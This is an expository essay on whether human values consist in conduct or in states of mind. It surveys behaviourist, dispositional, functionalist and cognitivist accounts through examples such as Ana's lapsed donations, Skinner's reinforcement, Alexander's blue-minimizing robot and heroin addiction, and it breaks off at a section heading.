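# Behaviourist and cognitivist accounts of human values: can values be identified from conduct alone?

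## What is at issue between behaviourists and cognitivists about values?

Behaviourists and cognitivists disagree about what it is for a person to hold a value such as honesty, loyalty or compassion. Behaviourists hold that a person's values are patterns in what the person does or would do, or at least that conduct is the only evidence for them. Cognitivists hold that values are states of mind, such as judgements or conceptions of what is desirable, and that conduct expresses them imperfectly. The dispute arises in philosophy, economics, psychology and sociology, and it bears on how much an observer could learn about someone's values from conduct alone.

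Behaviourists and cognitivists disagree about whether a person's values consist in her conduct or whether her conduct is only evidence of them. Suppose that Ana gives 50 pounds a month to her local hospice and tells a friend that she does so because she values compassion. After some years she stops, and for a whole year the hospice receives nothing from her. If the friend now wonders whether Ana values compassion, he might be asking what would show that she does or what would make it true. These questions can have different answers. A rash can show that a child has measles, but having measles consists in having the infection, which may be present before any rash appears. Ana's payments might likewise be evidence of her compassion, or her compassion might consist in those payments and other acts like them.

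Conduct is what a person observably does, including what they choose and refuse. It does not include what people say about their values, such as her remark to the friend. If it did, nobody could ask whether an observer could identify a person's values without such statements.

### Value, preference, desire and motive

In everyday speech, people often use "value", "preference", "desire" and "motive" interchangeably. A value is something a person holds to be worth pursuing, protecting or living by, across many situations. If compassion is one of Ana's values, it ought to affect how she treats a grieving colleague as well as how she uses her money. "Holds" is deliberately vague here, because behaviourists and cognitivists disagree about what it is to hold a value. A preference is narrower, since it is only one person's ranking of one option above another. Ana would rather give her 50 pounds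 to the hospice than to the donkey sanctuary. She also prefers tea to coffee, which need have nothing to do with what she thinks worth living by. A desire is a pull towards some object or state, whether or not the person approves of it. On a cold evening, Ana wants to stay by the fire instead of visiting a sick neighbour. A motive is what moved a person to do a particular act. Ana may have set up the payments out of grief for her father, or because she wanted to look generous in front of her sister.

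Williams and Albert draw similar distinctions in *Values*, an encyclopedia entry on the term's use in the social sciences, and add that values, desires and motives affect one another. Many motives can strengthen a person's commitment to one value. A value can also produce desires, as when someone who has neglected a duty wants to be rid of the discomfort. They also distinguish values from norms, which are rules about what particular people should do in given circumstances. The rule that a teacher must not favour some pupils in marking is a norm, and the values of equality, honesty and humanitarianism may all support it.

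*Social Values and Norms*, another encyclopedia entry, distinguishes values, which have a cognitive element, from motives, which can come from emotions or drives. A behaviourist cannot accept this as a neutral starting point, because it assumes that every value includes a belief. A neutral way to distinguish values from motives is by scope, since a value must apply across many acts while a motive belongs to one.

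### The desired and the desirable

During the year without payments, Ana's conduct does not match what she professes. In 1956 the American philosopher Charles Morris distinguished operative values, which show in what people choose, from conceived values, which are what people hold to be preferable. Ana may keep compassion as a conceived value throughout the year while it has lapsed as an operative one, at least in this part of her life. Morris counted both as values, so in his terms the friend's question has two answers.

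The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn instead distinguished the desired, what a person wants, from the desirable, what the person thinks it right or proper to want. He defined values as conceptions of the desirable that influence selective behaviour, meaning the choice of one course when others were open. Williams and Albert rank this definition among the more widely accepted in social science. Ana desires to stay by the fire, but she thinks it desirable to visit the neighbour, even on evenings when she has no wish to go. If she regularly stays in, Morris could count comfort as one of her operative values, but Kluckhohn could count it as a value only if she also thought comfort a proper thing to want.

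Kluckhohn defined values strictly because behavioural scientists sometimes equated a value with the strength of a drive. In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, Kluckhohn (1958) called this a mistake, because science already had enough words for what an organism is motivated to do. He thought the term "value" useful only for lasting standards that influence behaviour and may conflict with what the person wants at the moment. As Williams and Albert point out, this excludes purely hedonic values. Under his definition, good food is not a value for someone who lives for it but has never thought the matter right or wrong.

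Kluckhohn counts as a cognitivist because he puts a conception at the core of every value, but he also requires the conception to influence what people select. If Ana had praised compassion all her life but never let it affect her choices, neither he nor a behaviourist would say that she valued it. Behaviourists and cognitivists therefore agree that values are connected to conduct, but disagree about how.

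In metaethics, "cognitivism" means the doctrine that moral statements, such as "compassion is good", can be true or false. Its opponents, whom Kluckhohn describes without using the label, take value judgements to be emotional or verbal assertions that are neither true nor false. Cognitivism about values is instead an account of what makes sentences such as "Ana values compassion" true. Behaviourists and cognitivists about values agree that such sentences are true or false. A person can think that nothing is really good or bad and still hold that Ana's values consist in how she conceives of things.

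Real cases can be harsher than Ana's. Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, recall the white Southern landowners Gunnar Myrdal talked to for his study of race in America. They told him how much honesty mattered to them, and he believed they meant it, but they also bragged about cheating Black people. Sociologists have since tended to split the concept of values. Orlando Patterson, for example, distinguishes the values people espouse from values in use, which drive their behaviour automatically. His distinction is close to Morris's.

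Martin and Lembo criticise both espoused values and values in use. They argue that espoused values predict particular actions poorly, and that hardly anyone except values researchers seems to ask people for them. Values in use always predict behaviour, but only because anything that drives behaviour counts as one, and by that definition a rock rolling downhill has values too. They propose speaking of interests instead. The rock example counts only against the loosest behaviourist definition, though. A rock has no alternatives and refuses nothing, so a behaviourist who looks at what people choose and refuse can exclude it. Martin and Lembo also mention a leech that moves towards skin, which is harder to exclude.

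### What a behaviourist may be claiming

Different behaviourists make different claims. The constitutive claim is that Ana's valuing compassion is just a pattern in her conduct. The evidential claim is that only her conduct can be evidence that she values it. The methodological claim is that researchers should study behaviour and leave states of mind out of their theories.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find claims similar to all three in a defence of "mindless economics" that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer held that only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They also wanted every theory to take the form of a representation of choice, ideally one in which the person maximises something.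 Dietrich and List match these claims with older schools. They match the claim about evidence with psychological behaviourism, the claim about content with the logical behaviourism of the Vienna Circle and Gilbert Ryle, and the claim about method with the methodological behaviourism that John Watson defended. Gul and Pesendorfer were writing about preferences, in the tradition of revealed preference, in which an observer ascribes preferences to a person solely from the person's choices, but the same claims can be made about values.

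Dietrich and List argue that it is a mistake to infer the constitutive claim from the evidential one. Archaeologists work from pots, pans and other broken objects, but their theories are about how people lived, and paleobiologists use fossils to develop theories about the evolution of life. In the same way, an observer could accept that Ana's payments, visits and refusals are all the evidence anyone will ever have, and still hold that her compassion is a judgement that lies behind them. The psychotherapist Alfred Adler took a similar view of people's goals, while B. F. Skinner's behaviourism went much further. Inferring the constitutive claim from the evidential one requires an extra premise, for instance that whatever nobody can observe does not exist, which few people would accept about electrons.

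Conversely, someone may hold that Ana's compassion is only a tendency to act in certain ways, yet accept evidence for it other than her conduct, just as a chemist can tell from a glass's composition that it is fragile without dropping it. That evidence might include Ana's own forecast of what she would do, or conceivably a brain scan.

So the evidential claim needs a separate defence, and Dietrich and List see no principled one. They argue that the evidence available to a science grows over time, and that economists have no good reason to exclude verbal reports or physiological measurements permanently. Williams and Albert describe a similar mix of evidence in the study of values, where researchers draw on testimony, choices and especially what people reward and punish. An observer who followed their advice would notice if Ana, in the year when she gives nothing, scolded her brother for neglecting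 their mother.

These points support admitting other evidence, but they do not show whether conduct alone would be enough. It would be enough if it identified a person's values, meaning that the data fit only one hypothesis about them. If Ana's values are simply the pattern of her acts, a complete record of those acts settles what she values. If her values are something else, another person might act exactly as she does and still have different values.

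### What Ana does and what she would do

"Pattern of conduct" can mean either what a person has done or what the person is disposed to do. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, and a person can have one even if those circumstances never arise.

Behaviourism about actual conduct is hard to defend. It counts Ana's year without payments as a change in that part of the pattern, whatever the cause. It also implies that people cannot fall short of their own values, since their values are whatever they did. Albert, in her entry with Williams, writes that values are "by definition distinct from conduct", because rewards and punishments presuppose that people can depart from the standard. She is describing the value systems of whole cultures, and a definition cannot refute someone who proposes a different one. But her reason also applies to individuals.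 Ana may feel during that year that she has let herself down, which would make no sense if her values had lapsed with the payments.

A behaviourist can explain valuing in terms of dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, describes valuing one's marriage in this way. A person who values it puts time into working through tensions without grudging it, does not seriously consider an affair, would compromise a career for it, and reacts with alarm to an apparent change in the spouse's attitude. On this account, valuing depends on what the person would do across a range of normal conditions. Sleep or a foul mood can keep a disposition from showing without removing it.

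If Ana lost her job in January and would have resumed the payments as soon as she found another, her disposition to give lasted all year, and on this account her compassion may have lasted too. If she had the money but had stopped caring about the dying, her disposition did not last, though her bank statements could show the same missing payments. The dispositional version can also attribute compassion to a hermit who would help any traveller in trouble but never meets one. Counterexamples like these refute behaviourism about actual conduct but not the dispositional version, which is therefore much the stronger of the two.

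The dispositional account makes values harder to identify from conduct, because nobody observes a disposition directly. An observer sees only what Ana did in the situations that arose and has to infer what she would have done in others, so even a complete record of her life might not settle what her dispositions are. Schwitzgebel also accepts that a person may have a disposition and fail to show it in most actual cases, provided that something abnormal excuses the failures. Without an independent account of what is normal, a loyal friend could excuse any of Ana's lapses by calling the circumstances abnormal.

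Schwitzgebel is not strictly a behaviourist either. His dispositions include tendencies to feel and think in certain ways, so the pattern they form is not one of conduct alone. A worried spouse's alarm, for example, is a feeling before it is anything an onlooker could record.

### Functionalism

Functionalists offer a third option, on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other mental states and conduct. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. Ana's valuing compassion would be whatever state in her responds to other people's suffering, combines with her beliefs, and leads her to help. This state leads her to make the payments when she believes the hospice spends its money well, and to cancel them when she believes the directors are pocketing donations. A list of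 acts, actual or possible, would miss that the same value explains both the giving and the stopping unless it also mentioned what Ana believes.

Functionalists refer to other mental states when they define values, which separates them from behaviourists who want to define values by conduct alone. They need not be cognitivists, because the state that fills the role might be a judgement, a standing emotional sensitivity, or something for which everyday language has no name. Functionalism fits most easily under mentalism, the wider view that preferences and values are real mental states, cognitive or not. Dietrich and List, who defend mentalism in economics, note that psychologists often call it cognitivism, a broader use of the word than the one applied to values here.

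Functionalists can disagree about how much of a person's inner workings belongs in the causal role that defines valuing. Schwitzgebel imagines visitors from another star, the BetaHydrians, who readily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleasure when the trade succeeds, and picture themselves going home with plenty of it. People on Earth would find it natural to say that the visitors value molybdenum over gold, though nobody yet knows anything about their biology or how their minds are organised. Schwitzgebel's own account requires only this pattern of action, thought and feeling. A functionalist who takes the causal role from everyday psychology can agree that the visitors value molybdenum over gold, but one who includes some particular internal organisation in the role would first have to find out whether the BetaHydrians have it.

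## Could a value be nothing more than a pattern of behaviour?

A functionalist who says that Ana values compassion is still talking about a state inside her, whatever that state is made of. Behaviourists have tried, for different reasons, to account for values without such a state. The sociologist Franz Adler wanted concepts that researchers could test. B. F. Skinner believed that his theory of learning already explained what makes things good. Gilbert Ryle thought that anyone who looks for a mental state behind the conduct has misunderstood words such as "vain" and "kind".

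### Adler's four meanings of "value"

American sociologists were arguing about behaviourism a generation before Adler. In *The Uses and Limitations of Behaviorism in Sociology* (1930), Charles Ellwood described its purest form, which held that science deals only with facts that many witnesses can check, and that nobody can witness a mental process. On this view, a sociologist who explains what a crowd does by its ideas, emotions or conscious values has given up objectivity.

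Adler (1956), in *The Value Concept in Sociology*, argued by elimination. He sorted the uses of the word "value" into four groups. In the first, values are absolutes. Gostkowski (1958), in *The American Journal of Sociology*, a review of that journal for Polish readers, gives ideas in the mind of God as one example. In the second, values are in objects, material or immaterial. In the third, they are in people, as products of their biological needs or the make-up of their minds. In the fourth, values are what people do.

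Adler then rules out the first three. Science has no access to absolutes. A researcher cannot find the value of an object, such as a flag, by examining the object itself, so they have to watch how people treat it, which means studying conduct. Nobody can observe inner states apart from action. Adler concludes that what people do is all that can be known about their values.

His argument about objects is better than his argument about inner states. If a flag's value shows only in how people treat it, it is natural to think that the flag has value because of how they treat it. But Ana's compassion could be a judgement even if it shows only in her acts. An observer could still learn about that judgement from her acts, as Dietrich and List's archaeologists learn about past lives from pots.

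One objection is that a list of movements leaves out what the acts mean. Adler replies that the meaning of an action is the probability that other events will precede, accompany or follow it. On this account, the meaning of Ana's monthly payment consists of facts such as how likely it is to follow a hospice appeal or accompany visits to the sick. He similarly explains norms as sets of verbal and non-verbal behaviour, so his evidence includes what people say. In *A Unit Concept for Sociology*, Adler (1960) went on to propose the "behavior item" as the basic unit of the social sciences, defined as the smallest observable act of a living organism that has a meaning.

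Someone could know all these probabilities and still ask what Ana sees in giving. Adler would presumably say that there is nothing more to know. According to Gostkowski, Adler wanted to replace the concept of value with testable concepts such as "action" and "behaviour". So Adler only partly supports the view that people have values and that these consist in what they do.

Twenty years later Hawley (1976), in *Value as a Sociological Concept*, made a more practical complaint. He criticised a well-known study by Evon Vogt and John Roberts of five communities near Gallup, New Mexico. During a severe drought the Zuni and Navajo intensified their ceremonies, the Mormons held prayer meetings, the Spanish-Americans did nothing, and the Texans wanted to seed the clouds. Vogt and Roberts concluded that each group had responded according to its own value orientation. Hawley objected that they never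 said how to tell a group's values from the rest of its culture, and that sociologists who call a value the cause of some behaviour offer no way to check the claim. He thought sociologists have no technique for identifying the motive behind behaviour and should be content with studying behaviour itself.

If the only evidence that the Mormons value prayer is that they prayed, then their valuing it does not explain why they prayed. A researcher could avoid this circularity without becoming a behaviourist. She could infer the value from what they did during the drought and use it to predict what the same people would do in an epidemic. If the prediction came true, the value would help explain their behaviour, whatever the value consists in.

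### Skinner on what makes things good

Skinner offered a theory of why people come to act as they do, and derived an account of value from it. If a hungry rat gets a food pellet when it presses a lever, it presses more often, and Skinner calls the food a positive reinforcer. Rottschaefer (1982), in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, defines a positive reinforcer as something that makes the behaviour that produces it more probable. A negative reinforcer makes the behaviour that avoids it more probable, as when a rat learns to press a lever that prevents a shock. This differs from punishment, which makes behaviour less probable.

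In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner held that to call a thing good or bad is to classify it by its reinforcing effects. Good things are positively reinforcing and bad things negatively reinforcing, so he called the study of reinforcement "a science of values". On this view, goodness is a relation between a thing and the creatures whose behaviour it reinforces, roughly as being nourishing is a relation between bread and the people it nourishes.

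Skinner denied that feelings cause behaviour or make things valuable. Nutritious food reinforces eating because it keeps the organism working well and helps it and its species to survive, and the pleasant taste is at most a clue to that. He saw a parallel with evolution, since reinforcement keeps behaviour that has had certain consequences, much as natural selection keeps variations that help organisms to survive. Critics often took Skinner to mean that the good is whatever feels pleasant, a mistake Rottschaefer finds in three philosophers who wrote about Skinner in the 1970s.

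Skinner needs learned reinforcers to extend his account from food to something like compassion. A few things reinforce human behaviour because of how the species evolved. Others, such as praise and money, come to do so through a person's own history and culture. Perhaps Ana's father praised her as a child whenever she comforted someone, and in time the sight of another person's relief came to reinforce whatever she had done to bring it about. A follower of Skinner could then say that, for Ana, valuing compassion consists in having her conduct reinforced by other people's relief.

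An old objection is that the theory is circular. If a reinforcer is whatever makes behaviour more frequent, then saying that Ana gives often because giving brings her a reinforcer explains nothing. The psychologist Paul Meehl answered in 1950 that whatever reinforces one kind of behaviour usually reinforces others too. An experimenter who finds that food strengthens lever-pressing can predict that it will also strengthen running through a maze, and that prediction may turn out to be wrong. Vogt and Roberts could give the same reply.

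Skinner's critics also raised the case of the sadist. If another person's pain reinforces the sadist's conduct, Skinner seems to have to call that pain good. Rottschaefer replies that a science of behaviour looks for reinforcers common to the whole species, which ultimately serve survival, and that what reinforces one odd individual does not settle what is good. This may rescue Skinner's ethics, but it moves away from what a particular person values, which is better identified by what reinforces that person. The theory then implies that the sadist values cruelty, as most people would say.

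*Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes an "allegedly true" story about a professor who paced while lecturing on conditioning. His students agreed to look interested and lean forward when he moved to the left, and to look bored when he moved to the right. By the end of term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner. When they asked him why, he was surprised, because he had not noticed. According to the essay, there is no right answer to whether he had a bias towards the left side of the room or a preference for attentive students.

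Skinner could, at least in principle, test whether a professor who keeps lecturing from one corner is drawn by the corner itself or by his students' attention. If the students start leaning forward when he moves right, away from the corner, and he begins to move that way, then their attention was the reinforcer. But this would not be enough to show that attention is one of his values. He might think it vain to care whether students look interested, and be embarrassed to learn how they had influenced his movements. Reinforcement explains how a habit formed, but people can form habits around things they do not consider worth pursuing.

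### Ryle and the search for something behind the conduct

Ryle was more interested in what people mean when they describe one another than in where habits come from. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagines a visitor to Oxford who is shown the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is just the way everything he has seen is organised. Ryle called this a category mistake, and thought that philosophers make the same mistake when they look for the mind as something separate from intelligent conduct. He would probably have said that a friend who had watched Ana pay, visit and console for years and then asked where her compassion was had made it too.

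A disposition takes the place of the hidden state. Ryle compares two explanations of why a glass broke, that a stone hit it and that it was brittle. The stone hitting it is an event, while brittleness is a matter of what the glass would do if something hit it. Explaining a man's boast by his vanity is like explaining the break by brittleness. The boast is an instance of a general truth about him, that whenever he sees a chance to win admiration, he does what he thinks will win it. He need not have felt a pang of vanity just before he spoke.

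Unlike brittleness, which shows itself in one main way, vanity shows itself in many, such as boasting, sulking at criticism and reading one's own reviews. Values would also show themselves in many ways. Schwitzgebel takes from Ryle the further point that dispositions differ in kind, since some are capacities and others are tendencies. A husband may be able to smooth over tensions in his marriage but have no tendency to do so, and a capacity he never uses is a poor reason for saying that he values the marriage.

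The weak spot in Ryle's analysis of vanity is the phrase "does what he thinks will win it", which brings in a belief. What people do depends on what they believe as well as on what they want, so he cannot describe the disposition by conduct alone. He would reply that beliefs are dispositions too, but their descriptions will mention wants, so he never reaches a description free of mental words. This is a serious problem for a behaviourist who hopes to define values by observable conduct, but not for Ryle if he only wants to deny that there are hidden inner events.

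### Is valuing as "a way of living" still behaviourism?

Schwitzgebel describes his view as what may follow from Ryle's approach once inner experience counts fully alongside outward behaviour. His motto is that to have an attitude is "to live a certain way". On this view, valuing something means having dispositions that fit well enough with a stereotype, the cluster of traits that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of someone who values it.

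He contrasts "deep" accounts, which identify an attitude with something underneath such patterns, with "superficial" ones, which identify it with the patterns themselves. He defends a superficial account with the example of an imaginary woman, Andi. A future brain scanner finds a sentence stored in her head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". Yet she would guess three feet if anyone asked, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Most people would say she does not believe the stored sentence. Similarly, if a scanner found "compassion is worth living by" in the head of a man who never helped anyone, never felt moved to and never thought worse of himself for it, few people would say he valued compassion. This is a difficulty for cognitivists who think of a value as a stored judgement.

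Schwitzgebel calls a superficial account behaviourist if the patterns are mainly ones of outward behaviour, intellectualist if they are mainly patterns in what the person would endorse, and "liberal" if inner experience and other thoughts count equally with both. He calls his own account liberal, not behaviourist. Suppose Ana had a twin who would act exactly as she does in every situation but felt nothing when other people suffered. A strict behaviourist has to say that the twins have the same values, but Schwitzgebel can say that the unfeeling twin fits the stereotype of a compassionate person less well. On that view, an observer who knew everything both women would do could not tell from that alone which of them valued compassion more fully.

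Schwitzgebel keeps the behaviourist idea that no further fact lies beneath a person's pattern of dispositions. He describes Alfred, a manager who owes much of his career to an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred sincerely tells his wife that he is grateful, but he reacts to Bertie with gratitude when Bertie looks rumpled and insecure and with resentment when Bertie looks sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and he thinks that a full description of Alfred's dispositions leaves nothing more to report. If many people's values are like Alfred's gratitude, an observer may fail to identify them even with perfect evidence, because it is neither simply true nor simply false that the person holds the value.

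A drawback of this account is that the stereotypes belong to the people describing someone. Schwitzgebel defers by default to the judgement of "our well-educated English-speaking peers", and he accepts that describers may weigh parts of a stereotype differently according to their interests. Two observers might then agree on everything that Ana would do, think and feel, yet disagree about whether she values compassion, and nothing about Ana would show which of them is right. That seems tolerable for borderline cases like Alfred's, but it would be stranger for someone who had given her life to a cause.

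### The blue-minimizing robot

Behaviourists who say that a value is only a pattern of behaviour face the problem that someone may agree about the pattern and conclude that there is no value. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, scans the scene, and fires at any part of the image whose blue component passes a certain threshold. Anyone who watched it for a while would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue things.

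Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that throws a blue hologram into the air. The robot shoots the hologram, without effect, every time it enters, whereas a machine that wanted less blue in the world would shoot the projector. Next he fits a lens that inverts the colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things instead. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence but no control over the laser does not change the robot's behaviour, even though the module can understand exactly what a hologram is and may even feel ashamed.

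One could still attribute a goal to the robot by making the goal more complicated, for example by adding an exception for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means fitting a curve so closely to existing data points that it predicts new ones badly. He concludes that the robot has no goal. Its designers may have had one, such as killing enemies in blue uniforms, but the robot only carries out its program. He calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", the latter being a system that picks whatever it expects to serve its goals best.

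In a sequel, *Behaviorism*, Alexander extends the idea to people. In his example, Wanda runs away from a wasp and says she ran because she was scared. Alexander thinks her history with wasps explains more than her fear does. He also thinks she has special access to some of what her mind produces, but none to the process that produces it. He treats a mind as a collection of physical and mental behaviours that spread or die out according to their consequences.

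If that is right, behaviourism about values becomes scepticism about them. Ryle and Alexander could agree on every fact about what Ana does and would do. Ryle would say that this pattern is her compassion. Alexander's reasoning suggests that there is only the pattern, and that "compassion" is an observer's interpretation of it, as "blue-minimizing" was. Adler had already moved towards this scepticism in wanting to replace the word "value" altogether. Behaviourists who want to keep values therefore have to explain why only some patterns count as values.

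Alexander partly answered this question in the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. A commenter drew on control theory, the study of systems that hold a quantity steady, to argue that the robot does have a goal. A thermostat on a workbench looks like a mere switch, but in a house it keeps the room at one temperature, and the robot likewise keeps the number of blue objects near zero. The commenter thought that the program explains the robot's goal without showing that the goal is unreal, just as optics explains rainbows. Alexander replied that a robot whose goal was really to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because that would leave more terrorists alive. For him, a goal has to stay the same when circumstances change, and the blue-shooting robot does not meet that condition.

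A behaviourist can accept his test, because it concerns what the robot would do. People often pass it. If the hospice closed, Ana might look for another one, and if her bank cancelled the payments by mistake, she would probably set them up again, in each case finding a new means to the same end. The robot is therefore a counterexample to the idea that any regular behaviour amounts to a goal, but a behaviourist can reply that a goal requires flexible behaviour, directed at one result through changing circumstances. How much human conduct is flexible in this way is an empirical question, and the robot example is no evidence either way. Another commenter guessed that many kinds of human behaviour are more like sets of instructions.

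Another commenter in the thread departed from behaviourism, pointing out that the robot does not care what it "actually wants", whereas people do. An observer need not rely on what people do automatically, because he can ask them, and they can think before they answer. The commenter said that, if asked what he would want if his whole picture of the world changed, he might reply that he did not know and would like to defer to a wiser version of himself. He also denied that people are irrational when their stated preferences differ from what their behaviour suggests. On this view, a person's reflection has some authority over their observed habits.

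Someone else then imagined a robot that can speak. When asked whose judgement it would trust about its own wants, it gives a thoughtful, humble answer about a wiser and kinder version of itself, then goes back to shooting blue things. Statements that have no effect on what the speaker does are poor evidence of a value, so the ability to answer questions cannot be all that separates people from the robot. The difference must be that human reflection at least sometimes changes conduct. Ana might look back over her year without payments, decide that she has let herself down, and start again. A behaviourist can count this as one more disposition, to change course after thinking, while a cognitivist will say that the value was in the thinking all along.

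### Radios, weather and pain

Three imaginary cases separate values from dispositions to act, and behaviourists have something to say about each of them.

Warren Quinn's "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear music or the news, he does not dislike silence, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on. Quinn used the case to argue that a bare disposition gives nobody a reason to act, but it also applies to values. The man's tendency is stable across many situations, yet it would be odd to say that he values radios being on.

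The behaviourist's best reply is that the man's disposition is too limited to count as a value. Someone who valued working radios would do more than turn knobs. He would repair broken radios, complain when a café switched its radio off, and teach his children to do the same. Above all, he would refuse a pill that took the urge away. If Quinn's man would gladly take the pill, his conduct already shows that he does not value what he does, and the behaviourist has explained the case without appealing to his mental states. Quinn's defenders can add the missing dispositions one by one, until the man fights off doctors who try to remove the urge but still sees no point in anything he does for radios. Some people will say that he now values radios being on, since he lives as if nothing mattered more. Others will say that his affliction has only got worse. The second view fits better with the idea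 that a value is something a person considers worth pursuing, and it counts against a purely behavioural account.

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the "weather watchers", intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They think about the weather, hope for sun and feel disappointed when it rains, but they cannot move or speak and have no dispositions to behave in any way. If such creatures are possible, desire does not require even a tendency to act, and presumably neither does caring about something in a lasting way.

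A behaviourist can compare the weather watchers to a paralysed woman who still values her friends and would visit them if she recovered. But her body once carried out her intentions, so it is fairly clear what recovery would mean for her. Weather watchers have never been able to act, and to say what one would do with arms and legs is to describe a different creature. A behaviourist might do better to limit the theory to human beings, who can all act or once could, apart from some people paralysed from birth. That protects a claim about how human values usually come about, but it gives up the claim about what valuing is. Schwitzgebel does not have to restrict his account so much, because the weather watchers' hopes and disappointments are part of the pattern he looks for.

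In "Brains and Behavior" (1963), Hilary Putnam imagines the super-Spartans, who feel pain as other people do but think it so important not to show it that they never wince or cry out. At first they still mention their pains, in calm voices. Putnam then imagines a later stage in which they will not even admit to having any, and their children are born with the same self-control. If such people are possible, pain cannot consist in pain behaviour or a disposition to it.

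Behaviourists can say that the super-Spartans are still disposed to wince, but that a stronger disposition holds this one back, so they would wince if they stopped caring about self-control. That sounds right for the first generation, but less so for children who have never had the urge. A behaviourist about values, however, can concede that pain is more than a pattern of behaviour without conceding the same about values. Pain is a feeling, and a person can have it for a minute without it affecting the rest of her life. The super-Spartans' values still show in their conduct. Anyone who saw them sit through surgery in silence would have good evidence that they valued endurance.

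A closer parallel would be a hidden value. Suppose that a prison guard values mercy but never shows any, because he fears for his family. He would be merciful if the danger passed, so a behaviourist can credit him with the value. Now suppose that he would not act mercifully or even hesitate in any circumstances, including when he was alone with a prisoner and perfectly safe. It is then unclear whether he values mercy, however warmly he thinks of it. Even Kluckhohn, a cognitivist, would say that he does not. Putnam's case is therefore a weaker objection to behaviourism about values than to behaviourism about pain.

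## If a value is a state of mind, what kind of state is it?

Someone who rejects behaviourism still has to say what kind of mental state a value is. The rival answers are easiest to compare when a person's judgement and desire conflict. Suppose Leo is addicted to heroin. He thinks the drug is worthless and knows it ended his marriage, but he takes it most days. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan describes his own addiction in similar terms. He wanted not to use and sincerely told his loved ones and doctors so, but he kept using.

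Someone judging Leo only by his conduct might conclude that he values heroin above everything else, but most people who knew him would say he doesn't value it at all. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, help to explain how those people could be right. They argue that an addict's brain differs in important ways from other people's, and that once addiction is under way the desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own". They don't conclude that addicts are helpless. People can do little to change how things look to them, but they can still decide how to act on what they see, and an addict may have some control of this kind over a craving. We therefore can't tell from Leo's relapses whether he could have resisted. Either way, he can very strongly desire something he doesn't consider worth pursuing.

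### Believing that something is good

The simplest cognitivist answer is that to value something is to believe that it is good. Michael Smith wrote in 1992 that "valuing is believing valuable". Kubala (2017) quotes this claim in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* among the views he opposes. On this account, Leo values staying clean but not heroin, because he believes that only staying clean is good. His craving helps explain what he does, but it isn't one of his values.

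David Lewis pointed out that this account could be circular. If valuing something is believing it valuable, and being valuable is just being worth valuing, the account explains neither. Smith's own work suggests how to avoid this. In the opening part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, he favoured analysing rightness as whatever people would be disposed to desire under suitable conditions. If goodness works the same way, Leo's belief that heroin is worthless is roughly the belief that he wouldn't want it if he were thinking clearly. That belief is about desire rather than valuing, so the account isn't circular, provided Smith can say which conditions are suitable without using the word "valuable".

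Gary Watson started from a similar position and later gave it up. In *Free Agency* (1975), he distinguished what a person values from what moves the person to act. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and suddenly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Leo is in the same situation nearly every day. But by 1987 Watson had decided that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", because a person can judge something good without being moved by it. Smith's formula implies that Leo values a clean life simply because he thinks well of it, whereas on Watson's later view thinking well of it is not enough.

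Everyday examples support Watson's change of mind. Kubala borrows one from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who notes that someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them. This need not be irrational, because valuing takes time and feeling, which are limited, while a person can judge any number of things to be good. Ana may think that sagas, lifeboats and string quartets are all splendid without having the time or feeling to spare for any of them.

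### Wanting to want something

In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reissue of his part of the 1989 symposium, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition depends on what valuing is, and Lewis says that to value something is to desire to desire it. For example, Leo desires heroin but wishes he didn't. A sober afternoon has little appeal for him, but he wishes it had more. On Lewis's account, he values the sober afternoon and not the heroin.

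Lewis thus treats a value as a state of mind but not as a judgement, which makes him a mentalist about values but not a cognitivist. Kluckhohn's "desirable" was what a person thinks it proper to want, whereas for Lewis a person values something if they want to want it, whatever they believe about its goodness.

Harry Frankfurt, who made higher-order desires prominent in philosophy in 1971, imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients. The doctor desires to desire the drug, but he hardly values it. Lewis could exclude him by counting only people who want the desire for its own sake, but that makes it harder to say where Leo's wish to be rid of his craving comes from. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008), a philosophy blog post, points out that such a wish is presumably not just a brute fact about the addict, and seems to serve other desires,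 such as a desire for good health. But if Leo wants heroin more than health, the same reasoning ought to give him an even stronger wish to stop caring about his health, since that concern gets in the way of using heroin, and few addicts seem to have such a wish.

A cognitivist can easily explain the difference. Leo wants to lose the craving because he thinks heroin is bad for him, and he doesn't think the same about health. If so, his judgement explains the higher-order desire, and Lewis's account has left out the more basic state. A defender of Lewis could reply that there are different kinds of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) notes that philosophers disagree about whether craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and having world conquest as a goal are all the same state of mind. If Leo's craving comes on when he sees a syringe but plays no part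 in his plans, it could be very strong without producing any further desires. This reply fits what Holton and Berridge say about addiction, but Lewis would still need to explain which desires can produce values.

### Belief, emotion and reasons together

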